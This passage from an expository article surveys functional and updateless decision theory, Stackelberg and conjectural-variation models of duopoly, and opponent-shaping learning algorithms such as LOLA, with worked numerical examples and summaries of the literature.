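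The difference matters in Transparent Newcomb, the version with two transparent boxes, where evidential and causal agents take both once they see the million. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. Suppose a functional agent sees the million, and let q be the probability that she would take the $1,000 if she saw an empty second box. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, her expected payoffs in dollars are

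EU(one box on seeing the million) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

EU(both boxes on seeing the million) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

One-boxing is better for every q. If she would certainly take the $1,000 from beside an empty box, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. She lets the contents of the second box vary in this calculation even though she can see the million, because if the function returned "both boxes", she would probably be looking at an empty box.

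Before the predictor acts, evidential and causal agents would also want to bind themselves to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as if one had done so. They compare the problem to one from Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. The driver, who can detect lies with 99% accuracy, offers a lift in return for $1,000 on reaching the city. Once safe, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but the driver will probably leave behind a traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason.

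Many people think the traveller should pay but the agent in front of the full box should take both boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to prevent herself in advance from making what will later be the rational choice.

Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy using the probabilities she had before observing anything. She can still respond to what she sees, since a policy may prescribe different acts after different observations, but she doesn't use an observation to discard the cases in which she would have seen something else.

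### Mechanised causal graphs

Functional decision theory thus changes both which dependencies count and how the agent treats observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate these changes by adding a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, whose value fixes that ordinary variable's probabilities given its ordinary parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written R here. When there is only one decision, the rule is the agent's policy.

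In the graph of Newcomb's problem, R has one arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism of the prediction, which has an arrow to the prediction. R therefore explains why the predictor is usually right, as the predisposition does in the simpler graph.

An evidential agent conditions on D and a causal agent intervenes on D, as before. A functional agent intervenes on R, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

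Transparent Newcomb has an extra arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses. The prediction can vary if she chooses R without conditioning on anything, but it is fixed once she conditions on seeing the million.

The mechanism variables also help to define such problems consistently. Suppose the predictor had to foresee simply whether the agent would one-box. An agent who one-boxes only when the second box is empty would then make every prediction wrong. In a graph, the decision and the prediction would depend on each other, which is a forbidden loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the decision rule. The predictor then only has to foresee what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which every decision rule specifies.

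In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, "intervening on the agent's rule" can mean two things. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the twins are programs with identical source code. A physical intervention changes what the code compiles to in one machine and leaves the other twin's rule unchanged. On this reading, the shared code is a common cause of both rules. A logical intervention changes what the code compiles to everywhere, so the other twin's rule changes too. Pearl's account of causation is physical. The causal graphs for the two readings fit the same correlation between the twins and differ only in what would happen under an intervention.

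### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory is evidential if the agent conditions on her choice, causal if she intervenes in a physical graph, and functional if she intervenes in a logical one. A theory is updateful if she chooses the decision D and conditions on her observations, and updateless if she chooses the rule R and doesn't condition on them. This gives six theories, each with its own quantity to maximize.

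| Theory | Quantity to maximize | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U ∣ D = d, Obs = obs] | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | E[U ∣ do(D = d), Obs = obs], physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | E[U ∣ do(D = d), Obs = obs], logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[U ∣ R = r] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
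| Updateless causal | E[U ∣ do(R = r)], physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | E[U ∣ do(R = r)], logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updatelessness and logical dependence are separate additions to causal decision theory. An updateless causal agent one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem because her rule physically influences the prediction. But she defects against her twin because her rule has no physical influence on her twin's. An updateful functional agent cooperates with her twin because their choices are logically linked, but she takes both boxes once she has seen the million. Functional decision theory as Yudkowsky and Soares present it includes both additions.

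An agent who chooses a rule is updateless only if she does so without first conditioning on what she observes. If she conditions on seeing the million before choosing R, the million is certain under every rule, so she does best with one that takes both boxes. In the twins' dilemma, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference.

A causal decision theorist can object to the updateless causal rule on the grounds that the predictor studied the agent yesterday, and nothing the agent does today can change the rule she had then. The updateless agent calculates what would happen if her rule had been different all along. That calculation is therefore correct for someone who designs the agent before the prediction, and the dispute is whether the agent should choose as that designer would.

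MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The two agree in all three problems and seem to disagree only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. Researchers can estimate the evidential quantity by observing agents with different rules, and the updateless causal quantity by randomly assigning rules to agents. Nobody has described an experiment that would measure the effects of a logical intervention.

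### Supposing that a computation had a different output

If a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity. A functional agent who asks what would happen if the function returned "defect" may therefore be asking about something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and they have no generally accepted theory of which counterpossibles are true.

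Yudkowsky and Soares describe this gap as the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They first write the theory with an operator that takes a logical statement and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they don't know how to define such an operator, so they assume that someone supplies the agent with a graph of logical dependencies. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though that claim may be a contradiction. This shows that people can reason under uncertainty about mathematics, but it is less helpful for an agent who has already worked out what her function returns and has to suppose otherwise.

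She could instead ask what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so she would have to suppose that the predictor's model had changed to match the new one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this brings back the original problem.

Schwarz has three worries about these suppositions. First, mathematicians who assume a falsehood to refute it accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If the functional agent did the same, she would conclude that if her function returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and also full. Second, he worries that her probabilities would become incoherent, because she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail. Third, it is unclear how far the supposed change extends. If the function's outputs in other problems change too, the agent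 may choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is perfectly possible. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can refer to the function the agent uses, or to whichever function she would be using in the imagined case. On the second reading, her algorithm could easily have returned something else, because she could have had a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that this reading suits most people, who don't know which algorithm they follow, and that it still supports one-boxing, smoking, and staying in Damascus.

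The twins are a harder case for this reading. If one twin had used a different algorithm, that would not have physically caused the other's to change. If the agent holds the other twin's algorithm fixed for that reason, she reasons like an updateless causal agent and defects. To cooperate, she has to suppose that both algorithms change together.

The two readings coincide for an agent who is certain she would be using the same function whatever it returned. A program that can read its own source code might be such an agent, and proponents of functional decision theory designed the theory partly for such programs. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even then. Philosophers have added impossible worlds to the usual theories of conditionals, and variables for necessary truths to causal graphs.

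Kocurek's own approach treats an impossible supposition as a change in the meaning of the agent's words. Under the supposition, she may give probability 1 to a sentence that is contradictory in its ordinary meaning. The theorist who describes her keeps the ordinary meanings of "and" and "not", so the probabilities remain coherent in the theorist's terms. This answers Schwarz's second worry, but Kocurek leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable.

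Demski has discussed two partial models in comments on William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The first uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved. So far it has produced conditional probabilities closer to those of evidential decision theory than to what functional decision theory needs. In the second, which uses the logic of provability, an agent derives a set of possible outcomes for each act from what it can prove. Demski thinks the general difficulty would be reason enough to reject functional decision theory if its rivals could avoid it. He thinks they can't, though he has withdrawn his argument that causal decision theory faces the same problem simply because physics is mathematics.

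### Which processes share a computation

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, a functional agent would need to know what depends on her decision function. MacAskill observes that a predictor can succeed without modelling that function. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might look only at nationality. A functional agent would then seem to treat the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion problem and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, which was to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

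Several commenters accept the verdict, because no output of the function would change the agent's nationality. Demski suggests there may be partial dependence. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a story they all read as children, an agent who also read it might suppose their choices would change with hers. That might shift the prediction slightly, but perhaps not enough to make one-boxing worthwhile.

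MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". One commenter replies that only a correspondence between the outputs matters, just as "one box" and "une boîte" are the same answer.

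But correspondences are easy to find. MacAskill notes that some process in the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changed with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such cases and that providing one is a major obstacle. He also suggests that logical dependencies could be subjective, like an agent's initial probabilities.

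Schwarz gives a case where letting a genuine copy vary leads to a bad result. Someone is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make her miserable. She believes her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably have had none and she would not exist. She prefers a miserable life to not existing, so the theory tells her to have a child. A causal agent holds her own existence fixed and has no child. A commenter on the post objects that the story is contradictory if every generation faces this choice and always decides alike. Schwarz replies that he meant a version in which they only probably decide alike, which is consistent.

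### Blackmail and the Bomb case

Another objection concerns updatelessness. Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar threat again. An agent who follows functional decision theory may refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already been blackmailed, because she can no longer choose to avoid the threat.

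Whether a functional agent pays a blackmailer depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay, and has probability e of mistakenly threatening an agent who would refuse. A policy of paying then costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average. If e is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses. Above 0.1%, she pays. Below that threshold, she refuses even when she knows the blackmailer has threatened her by mistake and refusing will now cost her $1,000,000.

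MacAskill makes the same point with a more extreme case, Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted she would take Right. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

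Causal and evidential agents pay the $100, but the functional agent takes Left and burns to death. If her function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left that box empty, so she would save $100. A policy of taking Left is fatal once in a trillion trillion cases. Given the probabilities before the prediction, the saving outweighs that risk unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

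MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. Demski replies that the agent in Bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor. The loss doesn't show the bet was unwise, and one should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem.

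Another commenter argues that MacAskill's principle would prevent people from making good bets. Suppose a predictor offers $2 against $1 on a fair coin, but will pay an agent who wins only if it expects that she would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. But after losing, she is certain that backing out would save her $1, so under the principle she should back out. The predictor expects this and never pays her.

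MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. He argues that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but found after tasting both that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, and points out that the best policy by her earlier probabilities is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the objection in the sandwich case, where what she observes doesn't depend on her policy. In Bomb, the observation does depend on the agent's policy, and the two sides disagree about whether she should still count the cases she now knows did not happen.

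Another commenter on MacAskill's critique asks what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, only her response to an empty box affected the prediction. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb takes Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Someone who cares only about herself could reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real and her choice does her no harm if she is the simulation.

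The commenter concludes that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark which person in them is the agent. Someone replies that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before seeing the boxes. The commenter answers that she didn't bind herself, and doesn't know how to show that taking Right would then be wrong.

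## Stackelberg reasoning and assumed responses

In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent treats the prediction as varying with her decision. Economists have studied a similar choice since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm, the leader, sets its output first, and another, the follower, sees this and adjusts. The leader influences the follower causally, so causal decision theorists have no objection to its reasoning. Disputes arise when a player reasons like a leader even though the other player can't see its choice.

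### The leader's problem

Suppose the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y. Let R(x, y) be the leader's payoff and S(x, y) the follower's. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, define the follower's best response to each x, and then the leader's choice, in this way:

y*(x) = argmax over y of S(x, y)

x* = argmax over x of R(x, y*(x))

In a Nash equilibrium, the first player's strategy satisfies a different condition:

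x* ∈ argmax over x of R(x, y*)

Here y* is a constant, the strategy the second player actually uses, although in both cases the second player plays a best response to the first. In the template f(y, x), the leader maximizes f(x, x).

If the follower has exactly one best response to each leader strategy x, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always choose its equilibrium strategy and the follower would respond with its own. If the follower has several best responses, *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) defines the leader's choice by assuming the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader.

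When the payoffs are smooth, one can split the effect of a small change in x into two parts:

dR/dx = ∂R/∂x + (∂R/∂y) · (dy*/dx)

The first term is the direct effect, with the other player's strategy held fixed. The second is the indirect effect through the other player's response. A Nash player ignores the second term and sets the first to zero, while a leader sets their sum to zero.

### A market with two firms

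Two firms make the same product at no cost. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1's profit is

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂)

The direct effect of extra output on this profit is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ per unit, which is zero when q₁ = 6 − q₂/2. This is firm 1's best response, and firm 2's has the same form. In the Nash equilibrium, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium when firms choose quantities, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 at a price of 4.

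If firm 2 instead observes q₁ before it chooses, it cuts its output by half a unit for every unit that firm 1 adds. At the Cournot outputs, each unit firm 2 cuts raises firm 1's profit by 4, because the price rises by 1 on all 4 of firm 1's units. The indirect effect of expanding is therefore worth 2 per unit to firm 1, while the direct effect is zero, so firm 1 should expand. Substituting firm 2's response into firm 1's profit formula gives q₁(6 − q₁/2), which is highest at 6 units. Firm 2 then produces 3 units, the price is 3, and firms 1 and 2 earn 18 and 9. At these outputs, the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +3.

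If both firms make 6 units because each expects the other to follow, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental when the two players' leader strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium, as here and in Chicken. Both players can safely lead in some other games, such as the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together but a hunter who tries alone fails. If both choose as leaders, they reach the better equilibrium. Levi and colleagues also examine a market with no Nash equilibrium, in which two leaders each get 0 and a leader whose opponent switches to a best response loses only 0.654.

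Suppose instead that the two firms follow the same decision procedure and know it, like the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A functional agent then assumes that the other firm will produce whatever quantity she chooses. She maximizes q(12 − 2q), so each firm produces 3 units, the price is 6 and each firm's profit is 18.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds the other's output fixed | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
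| Firm 1 leads and firm 2 follows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both try to lead | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both know that they choose alike | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |

The leader and the twins both expect the other firm's output to change with their own, but in opposite directions. The leader expects the follower to make less if the leader makes more, so it expands. Each twin expects the other to make more if she does, so she holds back. The leader happens to earn the same profit as each twin, but it gains partly at the follower's expense, and the two firms together earn 27 instead of the 32 they would earn in Nash equilibrium. The twins together earn 36, as much as a single firm with no competitor.

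### Conjectural variations

Economists describe assumptions of this kind with a conjectural variation, r. This is the amount by which a firm assumes the other firm's output would change for each unit it added to its own. Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, traces the idea to Arthur Bowley's work of 1924 and gives the example of Britain deciding how much oil to sell alongside the OPEC cartel. If r is 0, Britain believes OPEC would not respond to an increase. If r is 1, it believes OPEC would match the increase, and if r is 10, that OPEC would add ten barrels for each extra British barrel.

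Julien, Musy and Saidi (2014), in *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations*, write firm 1's assumption about firm 2 as

assumed q₂ = q₂* + r(q₁ − q₁*)

where q₁* and q₂* are the equilibrium outputs. Firm 1 is thus right about what firm 2 makes in equilibrium, and r matters only when it considers making something else. Its profit is at a maximum when

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ − rq₁ = 0

The last term on the left is the indirect effect. If both firms assume the same r, each makes 12/(3 + r) units.

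| Assumed response r | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| −1/2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If both firms assume r = 1, they reach the twins' result, and if both assume r = 0, they reach the Cournot equilibrium. If firm 1 assumes r = −1/2 and firm 2 assumes r = 0, they make 6 and 3 units, the same quantities as a Stackelberg leader and follower, even though the firms in this model choose simultaneously.

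When both firms assume a response of −1/2, each produces 4.8 units, compared with 6 units each for two would-be leaders. Each would-be leader wrongly expects the other to produce only 3 units. Julien and colleagues point out that firms with conjectural variations don't make this mistake about each other's output.

The approach's flexibility makes it hard to test. Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, notes that almost any pair of outputs is an equilibrium for some pair of conjectures. The theory therefore predicts very little unless something determines what the firms assume.

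### Consistent conjectures

Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed that a firm's conjecture should equal the slope of its rival's reaction function, which gives the rival's most profitable output for each output the firm might choose. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm is right about what the other does. Bresnahan's condition also requires each firm to be right about how the other would react to a small change in its own output. Müller and Normann (2005), in *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*, attribute the idea's appeal to its similarity to rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts agree with the model that describes them. Bresnahan also proved that only one solution meets his condition when demand is linear and costs are quadratic, which removes the excess flexibility in that case.

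In the market above, a firm that assumes r has the reaction function

q₂ = (12 − q₁)/(2 + r)

so its output actually falls by 1/(2 + r) for each unit that the other firm adds. The Cournot assumption fails Bresnahan's test, because two firms that both assume no response have reaction functions with a slope of −1/2. If both change their assumption to −1/2, the slopes become −2/3. If they then assume −2/3, the slopes become −3/4, and further corrections bring them ever closer to −1. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) describes consistent conjectures as the fixed points of such an iteration. Here the fixed point solves

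r = −1/(2 + r), or (r + 1)² = 0

so r = −1.

A firm that assumes −1 believes that the other firm will offset any change in its output, leaving the price unchanged. Selling more then looks profitable as long as the price is above cost, so both firms expand until the price equals cost, which here is zero. Holt points out that the two reaction functions then coincide, so any outputs that add up to 12 are an equilibrium, including 6 each. Rasmusen warns against confusing this result with perfect competition, which it resembles. A firm in perfect competition correctly believes that it is too small to affect the price, while each of these firms believes that a large competitor will offset whatever it does.

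The extreme result depends on the absence of costs. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, set a firm's total cost at cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The consistent conjecture then solves r = −1/(2 + r + c). If c is 1, r is about −0.38, and each firm in this market makes about 3.3 units, compared with 3 in the Cournot equilibrium. Firms with consistent conjectures therefore still compete harder than Cournot firms, but the price stays above the cost of the last unit.

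### Responses that never happen

The main objection to consistent conjectures is that firms choosing simultaneously in a one-shot game cannot respond to each other. Rasmusen calls the idea "rather hazy" about what happens in such a game, and argues that for neither firm to be mistaken, each must assume that the other will not respond.

Suppose both firms make 6 units and each assumes a response of −1, so that if it made one unit less, the other would make one more. Firm 1 then believes that if it made only 3, firm 2 would make 9 and the price would still be zero. But firm 2 can't see the change, so it would still make 6, the price would be 3 and firm 1 would earn 9. The supposedly consistent conjecture is wrong about the only kind of change firm 1 can make, which is one that firm 2 doesn't see. Firm 2's reaction function describes what it would make if it expected a different output from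 firm 1, and firm 1 can't change that expectation by secretly producing less.

Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, objects that the responses depend on an invisible "deus ex machina" that does not optimize, and that the concept is therefore unsuitable for explaining competition between firms that do optimize. Daughety (1985), in *Reconsidering Cournot*, derives conjectures from a model in which each firm reasons endlessly about the other's reasoning, and finds that the Cournot equilibrium is consistent. He attributes the apparent conflict between Cournot equilibrium and consistency to a compounding problem in the earlier models.

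According to *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025), proofs that consistent conjectures exist generally require special settings. Bresnahan proposed a more general definition in 1983, but *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies it.

A defender can reply that the model was not meant to describe a single simultaneous choice. Holt quotes the economist Martin Perry, who regarded conjectural variations as a simple static picture of a market's complex dynamics, and consistency as the simplest adequate condition for rational behaviour in that picture. On this view, the theory should be judged by how well it predicts what people do when they meet repeatedly.

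Holt ran that test with 24 students in pairs, using a market much like the one above. The price was 12 minus half the total output, and there were no costs. Colluding students would make 12 units in total, Cournot players 16, and players with consistent conjectures 24. Because the price would be zero at 24 units, Holt added 45 cents to every payoff so that students would still earn money there. Each pair played at least seven rounds, after which every round had a one-in-six chance of being the last. The pairs' final total output averaged between 14 and 16 units, and no pair's exceeded 21.

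Holt then had 12 students play ten single rounds, each against a different person. In the last round, 7 of the 12 chose the Cournot output of 8. Some students had earlier chosen 9, at a cost of about a cent, and one explained that this kept the other firm's profits down. Consistent conjectures did better in some older experiments that Holt reviews. In one where students set prices, the average price was 19.5, compared with a consistent prediction of 19.2 and Nash predictions of 17 and 18. But these predictions are too close together for much of a test. Holt's own design separates the predictions clearly, and its results are strong evidence against consistent conjectures in this kind of market.

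### Observation and commitment

A leader needs the follower to see its choice. If firm 2 can't see firm 1's output, it has to guess. Suppose it guesses 6 units and so makes 3. Firm 1's best output is then 4.5, which earns it 20.25 instead of 18. If firm 2 foresees this, it makes 3.75, and firm 1 does best with 4.125. Repeating this reasoning brings both firms to the Cournot output of 4.

The same thing happens if firm 2 sees firm 1's output but firm 1 can still change it afterwards. Firm 1 therefore also needs to be committed, meaning that it cannot revise its choice once firm 2 has responded. It is committed if it has already made its 6 units and cannot store them, but not if it has only announced that it will make 6.

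If both conditions hold, firm 1 should make 6 units under Nash reasoning too, because it holds fixed firm 2's plan, "make 6 − q₁/2", rather than firm 2's output. The leader departs from Nash reasoning and causal decision theory only if it assumes a response that its choice cannot cause.

A firm can also commit itself by changing its own incentives. In a model by the economist Dixon, firms invest before they compete, and their investments determine how flexibly they can produce later. Müller and Normann show that a mistaken belief can also work as a commitment. If firm 2 knows that firm 1 assumes a response of −1/2, and firm 2 itself assumes none, they will make 6 and 3 units even though they choose simultaneously. Firm 1 is wrong about how firm 2 would respond to a change in its output, but it earns 18 instead of 16 because firm 2 takes that belief into account. The advantage would disappear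 if firm 1 could secretly correct its mistake.

Committing to a rule can be worth more than moving first. Suppose firm 1 still chooses its output first, but knows that firm 2 has already committed to matching it. Firm 1 then maximizes q₁(12 − 2q₁) and makes 3 units. Both firms earn 18, which is twice what firm 2 would earn as an ordinary follower. Firm 1 is right to assume a response of 1 because of firm 2's commitment, so the firms don't have to think alike.

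Firm 2 could use the same power to threaten firm 1, by committing to flood the market and drive the price to zero unless firm 1 makes at most a tenth of a unit. Firm 1 would do best to comply and earn about 0.6, leaving firm 2 with about 35.4. Without the commitment, firm 1 could ignore the threat, because once firm 1 had made 6 units, firm 2 would rather make 3 and earn 9 than flood the market and earn nothing. The threat would also fail if firm 1 had visibly committed to 6 units before firm 2 chose its rule. The advantage therefore goes to whichever firm commits first, and if both commit at once to making 6 units, they both earn nothing.

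Such rules exist in real markets. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) cites Brown and MacKay, who showed that firms can reach outcomes like those of conjectural variations by committing to pricing algorithms that react to competitors' prices.

### Repetition

If the same firms meet again and again, each can respond to the other's earlier choices without having seen the current one. Suppose each firm makes 3 units as long as both have always done so, and otherwise makes 4 from then on. A firm that switches to 4.5 units earns 20.25 once instead of 18, but only 16 in every later round. Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to each round's profit relative to the round before. Holding back is at least as good as switching when

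18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ)

that is, when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Repetition thus gives a firm a reason to behave as if r were 1, because extra output now leads to extra output from its competitor later. This is the opposite of the response that a Stackelberg leader expects.

Holt's game has the same threshold. When each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another (δ = 5/6), several pairs colluded. When players faced a new opponent every round, no pair colluded in the later rounds.

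Müller and Normann describe a more general result by Luís Cabral. For any linear market of this kind and any δ, some value of r gives the same output as the firms' best equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game with severe punishments, so economists can use r as a shortcut for the effects of repetition. Müller and Normann note that this result justifies only the predicted output, not the conjecture itself. The firms in Cabral's game still can't respond to each other's choices within a round.

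## Opponent shaping in learning agents

Learning agents that train together keep adjusting their policies to each other's behaviour, much as firms that meet repeatedly can respond to each other's earlier choices. A naive learner ignores this and improves its own payoff while treating the other agents' current policies as constant, like a player in the Nash deviation test. Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for how an agent's own behaviour changes what the others will learn.

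### From naive learning to LOLA

Let x be the agent's policy and y the other learner's policy, and suppose for simplicity that each is a single number. The agent's payoff is R(x, y) and the other learner's is S(x, y). A naive learner repeatedly changes x by a small amount in the direction that would raise R if y stayed the same:

x ← x + δ · ∂R/∂x

Here δ is the size of its steps. If the other learner is naive too, its policy changes at the same time by

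Δy = η · ∂S/∂y

where η is its own step size.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an algorithm known as LOLA. A LOLA learner considers its payoff after the other learner's next step, R(x, y + Δy), and treats Δy as something that depends on x. For small steps,

R(x, y + Δy) ≈ R(x, y) + Δy · ∂R/∂y

The slope of this expression with respect to x is

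∂R/∂x + Δy · ∂²R/∂x∂y + (∂R/∂y) · η · ∂²S/∂x∂y

It starts with the naive learner's gradient, ∂R/∂x. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, labels the remaining terms "anticipate" and "shape". The anticipation term, which contains Δy, corrects for where the other policy will be after its step. The shaping term, which contains η, measures how the agent's policy changes the step itself. Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term to concentrate on shaping, so their update is

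x ← x + δ · [∂R/∂x + η · (∂R/∂y) · (∂²S/∂x∂y)]

An older algorithm by Zhang and Lesser, which Letcher, Foerster and colleagues call LookAhead in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), predicts the same step Δy but treats it as a constant when it adjusts x. Its update therefore has the anticipation term but no shaping term. Letcher and colleagues point out that the other learner's next step depends on the agent's current policy, since the other learner can't see the updated policy until the step after. LookAhead is therefore right to treat the next step as a constant. But a change in x influences later steps, and the shaping term counts that influence early.

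In the market with two firms, the slope of firm 2's profit in its own output is 12 − q₁ − 2q₂, so each unit firm 1 adds lowers firm 2's next step by η. Each unit firm 2 cuts raises firm 1's profit by q₁, so the shaping term is ηq₁. Naive and LookAhead learners stay at the Cournot outputs of 4 and 4, where the naive gradient and the anticipation term are both zero, but a LOLA learner expands because its shaping term there is 4η. Its update is zero when its output satisfies the first-order condition of a firm with a conjectural variation of −η. If η is ½ and firm 2 is naive, the firms end up producing 6 and 3 units, the same as a Stackelberg leader and follower.

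Firm 1's influence on firm 2 is causal here, since firm 2 observes firm 1's output and learns from it. A LOLA learner still holds the other agent's learning rule fixed, and it ignores everything that happens after one learning step.

### LOLA in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Shaping would be useless in a single round with these payoffs, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by one point whatever the other player does. The other player's learning step therefore doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the shaping term is zero.

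In a repeated game, a policy can respond to earlier moves. Each agent's policy in the experiment consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) explains how shaping can lead to cooperation in this setting. If one agent becomes more likely to defect after the other defects, defection becomes less valuable to the other agent, which learns to defect less. A naive learner ignores this benefit because it assumes the other agent's policy won't change.

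In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98 per round, which indicates almost complete defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and most learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learners. The table gives the average payoff per round of the learner named in each row.

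| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better by using LOLA, whichever kind of learner it meets. A naive learner also does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, though it gets less than the LOLA agent does.

Foerster and colleagues then tried a second-order version, which assumes that the other agent uses LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA learner it got −1.17, less than the −1.04 that LOLA gets against itself, so neither of two LOLA learners had an incentive to switch to it. This suggests that mutual LOLA is stable, but only among learning rules of this kind. They acknowledge that an adversary using a broader search might still exploit LOLA.

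These agents knew each other's policies and could calculate the gradients exactly. When they had to estimate gradients from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also used a grid game in which agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but when it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were of their own colour, or about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

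### Approximations to a Stackelberg leader

Levi and colleagues show how to derive many shaping algorithms from the Stackelberg leader's problem by replacing the follower's best response y*(x), and the leader's search for the best x, with something easier to compute.

| Algorithm | What it assumes about the other policy |
|---|---|
| Naive learning | It stays as it is |
| LookAhead | It takes one learning step, which the agent can't influence |
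| LOLA | It takes one learning step, which depends on the agent's policy |
| SOS | It takes the same step as in LOLA, but the agent counts only part of its influence on it |
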